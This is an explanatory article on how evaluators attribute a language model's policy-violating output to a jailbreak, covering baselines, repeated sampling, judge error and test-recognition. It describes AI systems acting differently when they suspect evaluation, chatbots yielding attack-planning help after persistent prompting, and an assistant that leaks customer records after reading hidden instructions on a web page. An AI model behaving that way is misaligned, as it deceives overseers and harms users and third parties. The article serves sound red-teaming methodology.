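# Attributing a Model's Harmful Output to the Adversarial Input

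## What is being asked when an output is blamed on a prompt

Attributing a harmful output to an adversarial input means claiming that the input caused it. People who test the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely make this claim. A tester writes a prompt to defeat a model's safeguards, the model produces something its developer forbids, and the tester concludes that the prompt was responsible. The tester is often right, but language models produce text partly at random, and many occasionally break their developers' rules when somebody just asks. The forbidden output might have appeared without the adversarial prompt, and one transcript is not enough to tell whether it would have.

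*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent test by the US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress. Investigators asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) for help with violent acts and attacks on vital infrastructure. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours per platform, the investigators obtained from each one information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. The test leaves unclear whether the later prompts overcame safeguards that would otherwise have held, or whether the safeguards fail some fraction of the time and hours of asking gave them the opportunity. The initial refusals are consistent with both explanations, since a model that breaks its policy in one run out of five still refuses in the other four.

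### The model, the prompt and the verdict

A language model is formally a probability distribution over strings of text, which is the starting definition in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. A response is therefore one of many possible responses, and running the same input again may give a different one.

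The prompt a tester blames is only one of the things that affect the probabilities. They depend on everything in the model's context, which includes the system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's words), the user's messages, the earlier conversation, any documents a search component has fetched, and the results of any tools the model has used. The sampling settings also affect them. For instance, raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often.

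A policy violation is a response that breaks the rules set for the model, and the judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether a response does so. The rules can be complicated. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the hazardous behavior as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. For nine of the eleven kinds of hazard tested, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still counts.

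The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system. A jailbreak is an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around the restrictions on its outputs. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource that the model reads, such as a web page. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the group FAR.AI, several frontier models still fall short of a minimal standard for resisting readily accessible jailbreaks.

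Most jailbreaks transform a base request, which is the harmful request in plain form. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met under some rule for how many attempts each goal gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks.

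We will use an invented example from here on. An evaluator sends a base request to a model 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings. The judge finds 10 violations in these 100 runs, which we call the baseline arm. The evaluator then sends an adversarial version of the request 100 times under the same conditions, and the judge finds 40 violations in this attack arm. The evaluator picks one violating transcript from the attack arm and asks whether the attack caused the violation. For now, we assume that both rates are exact and that the judge makes no mistakes.

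### Switching the attack off

Causal claims about single events need an account of what would have happened otherwise. One standard tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable takes its value from the variables that directly influence it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate it with a forest fire. If the wood is dry and there is enough oxygen, a fire starts when lightning strikes or an arsonist lights a match. To work out what would have happened without lightning, we set the lightning variable to "none", regardless of the weather, and leave the other equations unchanged. The fire then depends only on the match. Setting a variable from outside the model like this is called an intervention.

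A language model fits the same scheme. In the diagram below, an arrow runs from each item on the left to the response, and another runs from the response to the verdict.

```
base request       ──┐
attack (on / off)  ──┤
rest of context    ──┼──►  response  ──►  judge's verdict
sampling settings  ──┤
random draws       ──┘
```

Ravfogel and colleagues show how to write token generation in this form. The model computes a score for each candidate token, and the sampler adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Fixing the random numbers makes the process deterministic.

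The baseline arm is then an intervention, "attack off", repeated 100 times. An evaluator who sets the prompt and holds the rest constant avoids confounding. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains how confounding arises in medical records. A doctor may have given one treatment mainly to sicker patients, so a difference in outcomes reflects the patients as much as the drug. Confounding returns when the evidence comes from the logs of a deployed system. People who type jailbreaks probably also ask for worse things, so a raw comparison of their conversations with everyone else's would mix the effect of the jailbreak with the effect of the request.

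For a single transcript rather than a rate, statisticians use potential outcomes, which *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) sets out for legal cases. Each case has one outcome that would follow with the exposure and one that would follow without it. Here the exposure is the attack. Because the run included the attack, the evaluator can see the verdict with it (a violation) but not the verdict the same run would have received without it.

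Rerunning a model without the attack does not fully settle what the original run would have produced. A computer, unlike a patient, can repeat a run, but the new response comes from new random draws unrelated to the original ones. An evaluator who has recorded the original draws can reuse them, but the result then depends on how the sampler turns draws into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two causal models can give the same outcome for every intervention and still differ on what a particular run would have produced. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that, without a model of how the sampler picks tokens, nobody can determine what it would have picked under another prompt. Any answer therefore depends on an assumption, called a coupling, about how the random draws in the actual run correspond to those in the imagined one.

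### Four questions about one transcript

The problem of applying rates to single cases is much older than language models. Dawid and colleagues describe a woman, Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether to take aspirin. In a large hypothetical trial on people like Ann, 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without, which is all she needs to decide. Now suppose she has taken the aspirin, the headache has gone, and she wonders whether the aspirin cured it. She knows that both events happened but not whether one caused the other, and the trial does not directly measure that. Statisticians call the first question one about the effects of causes and the second a question about the causes of effects. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) observes that most statistical work on causation addresses the effects of causes.

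Courts distinguish whether something can cause a harm from whether it caused a particular harm. Dawid and Musio discuss a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established the general claim for the three lower doses. It accepted that the general claim could be considered for the highest dose, but found that the plaintiffs had not proved the individual cases. Philosophers draw the same distinction between type-level causation, a tendency of one kind of event to produce another, and actual causation, which links two particular events.

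"The prompt caused the violation" straddles this divide, and it can mean at least four things:

- Does this prompt raise the rate of violations?
- Would this particular violation have happened anyway?
- Which of the several inputs produced it?
- Who should answer for it?

Whether the prompt raises the rate of harmful outputs is a type-level question, and a two-arm experiment can answer it. In the invented example, the prompt raises the rate from 10 in 100 to 40 in 100. The effect varies among real models. Maple and colleagues sent 264 base requests to eight models with downloadable weights, in plain form and under eleven jailbreaks. Overall, violations rose from 11.08% to 18.65% of responses, but three of the eight models violated their policy less often under attack.

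The breakdown by hazard shows why results under attack are uninformative on their own. Under attack, requests about violent crimes drew violations 16.67% of the time and requests for sexual content 17.67%. Without a jailbreak, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The jailbreaks multiplied the violent-crime rate more than tenfold and, if anything, lowered the sexual-content rate. These figures are rough. The 1.56% rate represents only three violations in 192 responses, and Maple and colleagues warn that their automated judge makes too many errors for precise rates. They also chose base requests that had already drawn violations from at least two of twelve models. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the rates under attack would have missed that the jailbreaks greatly increased violations for one hazard but not the other.

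The evaluator is asking whether the violation in this particular transcript would have happened without the adversarial prompt. Ten in a hundred plain runs also go wrong, so this one might have gone wrong anyway. The probability of necessity is the probability that the violation would not have happened without the adversarial prompt.

If a violating transcript is picked at random from both arms combined, the chance that it came from the attack arm is 40 in 50, or 80%. Dawid and Musio call reasoning from an outcome to what probably preceded it backcasting. The 80% is the probability that an attack was present, not that it caused the violation. The evaluator already knows that an attack was present, just as a patient may be known to have taken a drug but have fallen ill for some other reason.

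Determining which input produced the violation requires looking at the whole context, which may include a permissive system prompt, a retrieved page and a dozen earlier messages alongside the attack. The "anyway" test can mislead here. Halpern and Pearl describe a house that burns down in one fire shortly before a second fire would have reached it. In this pattern, which philosophers call preemption, the first fire burned the house down even though it would have burned anyway.

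More than one input can be a cause of the same output. Dawid and colleagues give the example of a smoker who lives beside a polluted road and develops lung cancer. Because smoking and pollution may both have caused the cancer, Dawid and colleagues recommend speaking of "a cause" rather than "the cause", and the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than one.

Every verdict about an actual cause is relative to a causal model of the situation. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a virtue because it moves the argument to which model describes the situation better. An evaluator who treats the system prompt and the user's message as one variable called "prompt" cannot determine which of them mattered. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) argues that attribution should use the causal diagram of the individual rather than that of the population. Retrieved pages may cause many violations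 across a deployment, but if the search returned nothing in a particular run, no page can have caused the violation in that run.

Responsibility for the violation depends partly on norms, so rerunning the model cannot settle it. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove not only that the defendant's act caused the harm but also that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The parties who might be responsible for a language model's violation include the attacker, the company that deployed the system and the developer that trained it. An attacker may have intended harm even if the prompt made no difference, and a developer that sold its model as resistant to jailbreaks may be responsible for a violation that a jailbreak plainly caused.

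### What a wrong attribution costs

Some red teaming needs no attribution. Chouldechova and colleagues note that teams often use red teaming as an existence proof, to find examples of bad behavior that nobody had thought of. One violating transcript is enough to prove that the system can produce such a response. Difficulties arise when the tester also makes a claim about what caused the response.

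Wrongly blaming the adversarial prompt can make an ineffective attack look effective. Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a large comparison of jailbreaks that gave each attack about 50 tries per request but the plain request only one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, the best jailbreak had a reported success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain requests 50 tries, at a very high temperature, the success rate reached 0.83. This result covers only one model, and the 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable because they come from different judges. But most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage disappears when the plain request gets as many tries, and many of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6.

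An unsafe baseline can also go unnoticed. If the developer in the invented example blames the attack and trains the model perfectly to recognize and refuse it, violations in the attack arm fall from 40 in 100 to none, but the plain request still produces 10 violations in 100. Maple and colleagues suggest that developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is benign, and that such a system can score better under attack than without it. They offer this as one possible explanation for the three models that did so, but they cannot distinguish it from other explanations with their data, such as a failure to understand the transformed request.

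Blaming the wrong input can lead a team to repair the wrong component. For example, an AI assistant working for an employee might read a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions and then email customer records to a stranger. If the team blames the employee's message, it will tighten the filter on messages and leave the assistant open to the next such page. Blocking the page will also change very little if the assistant would have sent the records to anyone who asked. Rerunning the task without the hidden instructions would help tell these cases apart, although the team must first decide what, if anything, to put in their place.

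## Choosing the baseline

In the example of the leaked customer records, the team can rerun the task without the hidden instructions by deleting them, replacing them with ordinary product text of the same length, or removing the supplier's page. The assistant may send the records in one of these reruns but not another, so the team's choice can change whether it concludes that the instructions caused the leak. Evaluators who say an output occurred "because of the attack" mean "because of the attack rather than something else", but they often don't say what the something else is.

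### Causes and their alternatives

Philosophers usually assume that causation relates two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three rival views, which add an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. In 2005, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer defended the view that adds an alternative to both. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) quotes his formula, "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*", where c and e are the actual cause and effect, and C\* and E\* are sets of alternatives to them. To test such a claim, we suppose that the alternative cause had occurred and ask whether the alternative effect would have followed.

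In *Contrastive causation in the law*, Schaffer (2010) applies the account to courts. In one example, a lifeguard naps on duty and a boy drowns. If the alternative to napping is paying attention, the nap caused the drowning. If the alternative is leaving to smoke a cigarette, it presumably did not, because the boy would have drowned then too. Schaffer argues that lawyers tacitly take lawful conduct as the alternative, which is why nobody in court compares the nap with leaving to smoke.

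Weber and De Bal give an example from genetics that involves no norms. A guinea pig's color depends on two copies of a gene. Animals with BB or Bb are black, and animals with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes a guinea pig to be black, but having BB rather than Bb does not. Both statements follow from the same laws of inheritance, and only the alternative differs. For a white guinea pig, "bb caused the white coat" is true whichever alternative the speaker has in mind, because either of the other combinations would have made it black.

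The choice of alternative outcome matters as well. In another of Schaffer's cases, an unlicensed practitioner operates on a patient, who dies. What the operation caused depends heavily on whether the patient would otherwise have lived one more day or forty more years. Language models raise a similar issue because violations vary in severity. On the scales that Maple and colleagues use, a response can violate the policy by condoning a crime without giving any practical help. Suppose a plain request draws such a response and the attack draws full instructions. The attack caused the model to give instructions rather than empty approval. It did not cause a violation rather than a refusal, so an evaluator who records only whether each response violates the policy will see no effect.

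### Five candidate baselines

Many attacks wrap the request, for example in a role-play scenario. Evaluators can compare such an attack with at least five baselines.

| Baseline | What differs between the arms | Effect that the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The base request, unaltered | Everything the attacker did to the request | The attack as a whole |
| A neutral paraphrase of the base request | The adversarial features of the new wording | What the attack adds to ordinary rewording |
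| The base request plus inert text of matched length | The content of the added text | What the added text does beyond taking up space |
| The attack's wrapper around a harmless request | The harmful request | What the harmful request contributes once the wrapper is in place |
| No request at all | The user's entire message | Everything in the message, including the harmful request |

The unaltered base request is the obvious baseline for testing whether an attacker gains anything over simply asking. Chouldechova and colleagues formally treat it as an attack whose transformation leaves the request unchanged. On this view, the plain request should run under the same conditions as any other attack, including the same number of attempts. But this comparison cannot show which of the attacker's changes mattered.

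A neutral paraphrase makes the same request in other words, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Models can refuse one wording and answer another for reasons that have little to do with an attacker's skill, and this arm measures how often that happens. Keeping the paraphrase neutral is difficult, because replacing a blunt word with a clinical one may already be a weak attack, and spelling out the harm more explicitly may lower the baseline.

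One baseline replaces the text an attack adds with inert text of the same length, as a placebo. If an attack adds 300 words to a request, some of its effect may come from the length of the message rather than its content. This baseline works well for attacks that add text and leave the request intact, but poorly for attacks that rewrite the request. Inert text is also hard to find. A page of weather records may change the model's response because it is out of place, and an encyclopedia passage about chemistry may make a chemistry question look like homework. An evaluator can try several fillers and check whether the rate of harmful output changes.

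Putting the wrapper around a harmless request can reveal whether the wrapper alone leads to recorded violations. A role-play wrapper might cause a model to produce abuse whatever the user asks for, or the judge might react to the wrapper's style. This baseline does not measure what the attack does to a harmful request, because the harmful request is absent. Adding a plain harmless request completes a two-by-two design, in which harmful and harmless requests each appear with and without the wrapper. If violations rise only when the wrapper and the harmful request occur together, neither accounts for the rise alone. Evaluators can also pair whole conversations with harmless versions.

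Sending no request is the least informative baseline for a chatbot. A chatbot with nothing to answer will produce almost no violations, so an evaluator using this baseline would attribute nearly every violation in the attack arm to the adversarial message, even those the plain request would also have caused. The baseline is more useful for agents that act on a schedule or in response to incoming documents, since these can break a rule without a request.

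### The same attack against two baselines

In the invented example, the attack produces violations in 40 of 100 runs and the plain request in 10. Suppose the evaluator also tests a neutral paraphrase and finds violations in 25 of 100 runs. Compared with the plain request, the attack adds 30 violations per 100 runs, or three quarters of the attack's total. Compared with the paraphrase, it adds 15, or fewer than half. Both calculations are correct, so the share of violations attributed to the attack depends on the baseline.

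Comparing all three rates separates the effect of rewording the request, which adds 15 violations per 100 runs, from the effect of the adversarial features, which add another 15. This suggests that the model's refusals depend heavily on how the user happens to phrase the request.

Splitting the effect this way assumes that the attack rewords the request about as much as the paraphrase does. Some attacks keep the request's exact wording and append something to it. The paraphrase is then not an intermediate step between the plain request and the attack, so subtracting one rate from the other does not isolate the effect of any single change.

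A single paraphrase may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the evaluator writes five and finds violation rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 55%. The average is still 25%, but the attack's violation rate is higher than that of four paraphrases and lower than that of the fifth. Northcott (2008) argues in *Causation and contrast classes* that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause bear the right relation to the alternatives to the effect. If we apply that standard to rates, the effect of "the attack rather than a neutral paraphrase" is not well defined here. The evaluator can still compare the attack with the average paraphrase, as long as the results include the spread. With only one of these paraphrases, the baseline could have been as low as 5% or as high as 55%.

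### When the attack changes the question

Some attacks change what the user is asking for. Suppose the base request is for a ready-to-send phishing email, and the adversarial version asks for a lecture on how phishing emails persuade people, which the model gives. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, the judge scores a response against the base request, so a lecture with no usable email in it does not meet the attack's goal. A judge given only the altered request might count the lecture as a success because it fulfills that request. The attack rate and the baseline rate would then measure success on different requests.

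If the lecture does include a usable email, the attack has worked, but comparing it with the base request doesn't show why. The comparison also needs an arm that asks the new question plainly, without the wrapper, with the judge scoring the answer against the original goal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base request yields usable emails in 10% of runs, the plain request for a lecture in 38%, and the attack in 40%. Nearly all of the effect then comes from asking about the topic in a way that any student might. The attacker still obtained the email, and the attack still caused it relative to the base request. But blocking the wrapper would barely change the rate, because the weakness is in how the model handles ordinary questions about phishing.

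### Base requests that are not harmful

These comparisons all assume that answering the base request would break the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for the 160 base requests in the jailbreak comparison they reexamined. The original researchers had written ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. With no jailbreak and a single attempt, the reported violation rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. Both models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. In some categories, such as adult content, the rates were between 80% and 94%.

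Rates this high could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found plenty of evidence for the second explanation. The adult content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult website subscriptions work. Answering them would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

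They examined the ten requests on political activities using the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Only one would clearly violate the policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, and a model that answers "yes" has not generated any. The one clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the sample responses. Yet the original comparison had presented this category as a striking failure, with jailbreaks succeeding more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban.

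The close reading covers only ten of the 160 requests, and people could reasonably disagree about the seven borderline ones, so it does not establish what share of the full set was harmless. It does show how the choice of requests can distort a baseline before the first run. In an invented set of 100 requests, 40 are harmless. The model always answers these, with or without the attack, and the judge wrongly counts every answer as a violation. On the other 60, the attack raises the number of violations from 6 (10%) to 24 (40%). The evaluator will report a baseline of 46% and an attack rate of 64%. The attack then seems to increase violations by about two fifths, although it quadrupled them on the 60 requests that were not harmless. Harmless requests can even make an attack appear to reduce violations, if the model normally answers them but refuses when the attack makes them resemble a jailbreak.

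Comparisons between categories can also mislead because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, researchers rarely calibrate the difficulty of requests across categories. The requests in one category may be much harder than those in another. Running a baseline arm within each category helps, because both arms use the same requests, but it cannot fix a category whose requests were never violations.

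### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-chosen baseline can mislead if the model can recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when it does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, draws on tests the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the institute's findings. That figure comes from a single test, and a model that considers the possibility may still behave as it otherwise would.

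Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring changes in behavior. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how the company scores audit transcripts from 1 to 10 using readouts of the model's internal states. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's awareness of being evaluated to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

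The baseline is too low if suspecting a test makes the model refuse more often, and too high if it makes the model refuse less often. A blunt harmful request with no context looks like a test item, and a model that recognizes it as one may refuse more often than it would with a real user. Suppose the model in the invented example suspects a test in two thirds of the plain runs. It violates the policy in 5% of those runs and 20% of the rest, which gives the 10% that the evaluator measures. The attack reads like ordinary work and raises no suspicion, so its 40% rate is the same in the test as in deployment. The evaluator reports that the attack adds 30 violations per 100 runs, but it would add only 20 with real users, because the model would not suspect a test.

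The error can also go the other way. An attack full of strange text may arouse more suspicion than the plain request, which would lower the attack rate and understate the effect. A model might even comply more readily when it suspects a test, on the assumption that nothing it writes can hurt anyone.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test has two flaws. Some awareness never appears in the text and, as cheema notes, is visible only inside the model. The attack may also change how often the model becomes suspicious, so the remaining runs in the two arms may not be comparable. Making the test harder to recognize avoids both problems to the extent that it succeeds. AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic deployment environments. For attribution, both arms need the same realistic setting, because otherwise they would differ in more than the attack.

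### What the model usually does and what it should do

The baselines so far are statistical, meaning they measure how often the model violates the policy under some alternative input. Developers and courts often have a normative baseline in mind instead, which is what the model should have done. The model should refuse every harmful request, so the normative baseline for these requests is zero violations.

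Work on causal judgment helps explain why people shift from one to the other. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) cites research showing that judgments of actual causation depend on what people regard as normal. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none left. The department allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argued that people give priority to alternatives that replace something abnormal with something normal, and that "normal" can refer either to what usually happens or to what a rule requires.

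*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) builds this preference into the formal test for causation. When we ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause, we consider only alternatives that are more normal than what actually happened. Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations by normality to make causation a matter of degree, so that one event can be more of a cause than another. Their ranking can reflect many kinds of considerations, so whoever applies the formalism chooses whether "normal" means usual or proper behavior.

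Whether "normal" means usual or proper can reverse a verdict about a language model. For example, a badly trained model might violate its policy in 90% of plain runs and 92% of attack runs (invented numbers). If "normal" means usual, a violation is the normal response to the plain request, and the attack makes almost no difference. If it means proper, the normal response is a refusal, and the model's failure to refuse stands out as a cause in both the plain and the attack runs.

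A normative baseline is a standard, so evaluators cannot run it as an experimental arm. Comparing a model's behavior with this standard measures how far the model falls short of its policy, but not how much the adversarial prompt contributed. In the main example, the model violates its policy in 10 of every 100 plain runs and 40 of every 100 attack runs. Red teams that report only an attack rate often substitute the normative baseline for the plain-run rate without noticing. They assume the model would have refused the plain request because it was supposed to, so they attribute all 40 violations to the attack.

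Under Schaffer's legal test, what counts as lawful conduct depends on whose conduct is in question. A law-abiding attacker would not send the plain harmful request either, so the baseline is sending nothing harmful. Against that baseline, the attacker caused practically all of the violations, even if the wrapper was useless. An evaluator testing whether the wrapper works needs to compare it with the plain request, although sending that would also be wrong. A trial and a red-team exercise can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same transcript without contradicting each other.

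### If no baseline is uniquely right

Attribution is not arbitrary, even though the evaluator picks the baseline and nothing in the transcript singles out one alternative as correct. Once the evaluator has picked a baseline, the answer depends on how the model behaves. If the evaluator chooses the paraphrase in the main example, the attack adds 15 violations per 100 runs, not 30. Similarly, choosing to compare BB with Bb cannot make that difference the cause of a black coat, because both genotypes produce one.

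Some claims hold whichever baseline we choose, as in the white guinea pig example. The attack's 40% violation rate is higher than both the plain request's 10% and the paraphrase's 25%, so we can say "the attack raises the violation rate" without specifying which of the two is the baseline. "The attack accounts for most of the violations" is true only relative to the plain request, so anyone who makes that claim should state the baseline.

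The decision being made usually narrows the choice of baseline. Someone who wants to know what a malicious user gains from a published jailbreak needs the plain request. A developer choosing between training against one attack and training for robustness to wording in general needs a set of paraphrases. A developer considering a filter on the added text needs the inert filler.

The choice of baseline is open to abuse. A company that sells an attack tool benefits from a low baseline, and a developer defending its model benefits from a high one. Either can run several baselines and publish the one that suits it best. Evaluators can limit this by naming the main baseline before the first run and reporting the rates for the others alongside it. They should also publish the paraphrases and fillers they used, since no formal rule determines which ones count as neutral.

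## Sampling randomness, repeated attempts and judge error

After choosing a baseline, the evaluator needs to run each arm many times, because a single violating transcript could occur whether the violation rate is 90% or one in a thousand. The evaluator also can't tell from an attack-arm transcript how often the plain request would have succeeded.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's response to the same plain harmful request varies. Larsen sent each of 876 requests 20 times to each of four fairly small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one verdict. Some of this variation reflects uncertainty about partial answers. The average across models was 24.9%, but it fell to 17.8%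 when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, but the mismatches are concentrated in a minority of requests. The model complied fully at least once in 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, and in the median one of these, a user would need only about two tries to get an answer. If an evaluator sees the model refuse one of these requests, then adds an attack and gets an answer, asking again without the attack would often have worked too.

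### One try or several

The one-shot rate, *p*, is the chance that a single response violates the policy. Many evaluations instead allow several tries and count a success if any of them works. To find this best-of-*k* rate, we start with the chance that every try fails. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

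1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the invented example, the one-shot rates are 0.10 for the plain request and 0.40 for the attack. The best-of-*k* rates are as follows.

| Tries in each arm | Plain request | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Suppose an attack is useless, so its success rate on a single try is 10%, the same as the plain request's. In ten independent tries, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. If the evaluator gives the plain request only one try, they will report 65% for the attack and 10% for the baseline, and the entire gap will come from the number of tries.

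Giving both arms the same number of tries removes this error, but the size of the difference still depends on how many tries they get. With 50 tries each, the effective attack and the plain request have almost the same overall success rate, although the attack is four times as likely to work on any one try. Evaluators should therefore report single-try success rates even when they mainly want to know what a persistent attacker could obtain.

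The number of tries also matters for a single transcript. If a tester ran the attack ten times and kept the one violation, the fair comparison is with ten plain requests, which in our example would have produced at least one violation 65% of the time.

The formula applies only to one request with a fixed rate and independent tries, so it does not cover attacks that revise the prompt after each failure, or averages over requests with different rates. If ten requests each have a one-shot rate of 0.10, ten tries raise the average to 0.65. If one request always succeeds and the other nine never do, the one-shot average is also 0.10, but ten tries leave it unchanged. Real sets of requests fall between these cases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that the average rises much more slowly than the formula predicts because many requests have one-shot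 rates near zero.

### Comparisons with unequal numbers of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, gave the two methods very different numbers of tries. The method that scored 0.89 drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and related controls on sampling). A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. The method that scored 0.31 drew one response. A request with a 1% chance of producing a violation in a single try would produce at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two success rates do not show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods 392 tries.

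They also tested whether the decoding settings made the model less safe, as the original researchers had concluded. They sent the model 100 plain requests, drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

The one-shot and best-of-49 rates diverged because a higher temperature spreads the risk over more requests. Many requests that had often succeeded became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the average one-shot rate. But a request with a one-shot rate of 0.05 has a 92% chance of producing at least one violation in 49 tries, so the best-of-49 rate can be high even when many requests have only a small chance of success per try. Most of the apparent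 effect of the settings therefore came from counting a request as successful if any of its 49 responses was a violation. The one-shot rate rose more clearly in the smaller 7B version of the model, so the settings probably had some direct effect there.

Differences between requests also matter for the plain requests that nearly matched the best jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their success rate was 0.83 with 50 tries each at the unusually high temperature of 2.0. If every request had a 0.31 chance of succeeding on each try, which was the reported one-try average, practically all of them would have succeeded within 50 tries. The observed 0.83 suggests that some requests almost never work, however often a user repeats them.

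*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test under more normal conditions. The test used 50 requests, nearly all of them for something plainly harmful, and a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of the three judging methods found a violation by Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the method, and about 42% by an informal manual review. Repeated attempts alone therefore seem to defeat this older model's safeguards on a large share of requests, even without an unusual temperature.

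Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna 7B, another older model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack with one response per request succeeded 32% of the time, while a second attack with up to 25 responses succeeded 64% of the time. When they allowed each attack five responses, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the plain request both once and with the same number of tries as the attack.

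### Finding a prompt and confirming it

Extra tries are harder to notice during the search for a prompt. Suppose a team writes 1,000 adversarial prompts, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and tries each one once. About ten will produce a violation. If the team discards the rest, it has ten apparent jailbreaks, each of which succeeded on its only try. Their true rate is still 1%, so there is a 90% chance that all ten will fail if each is run again. If the plain request also has a rate of 1%, none of the 1,000 prompts had any effect.

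A real search would probably find some effective prompts as well. Suppose ten of the 1,000 have a true rate of 50% and the other 990 have a rate of 1%. After trying each prompt once, the team can expect about five successes from the effective prompts and ten from the ineffective ones, so two thirds of its "jailbreaks" would be due to luck. Running each of these ten more times would usually separate the two groups, because an effective prompt would produce five violations on average and an ineffective one would usually produce none.

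Testers therefore need separate runs for discovery and confirmation. During discovery, they can revise prompts, stop at the first success, and ignore failures, because they only need to find candidate prompts. For confirmation, they fix the prompt, run it afresh alongside the baseline, and exclude the discovery runs when calculating the rate for either. The number of fresh runs they need depends on the size of the effect, which we discuss under success criteria.

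The same error can affect the baseline. Testers often begin with requests the model has just refused, then look for an attack that changes the result. If they count that refusal as the baseline, they will record a rate of zero for every request they select, including those the model would answer 10% of the time. Running the requests again without the attack, and counting only the new runs, corrects this too.

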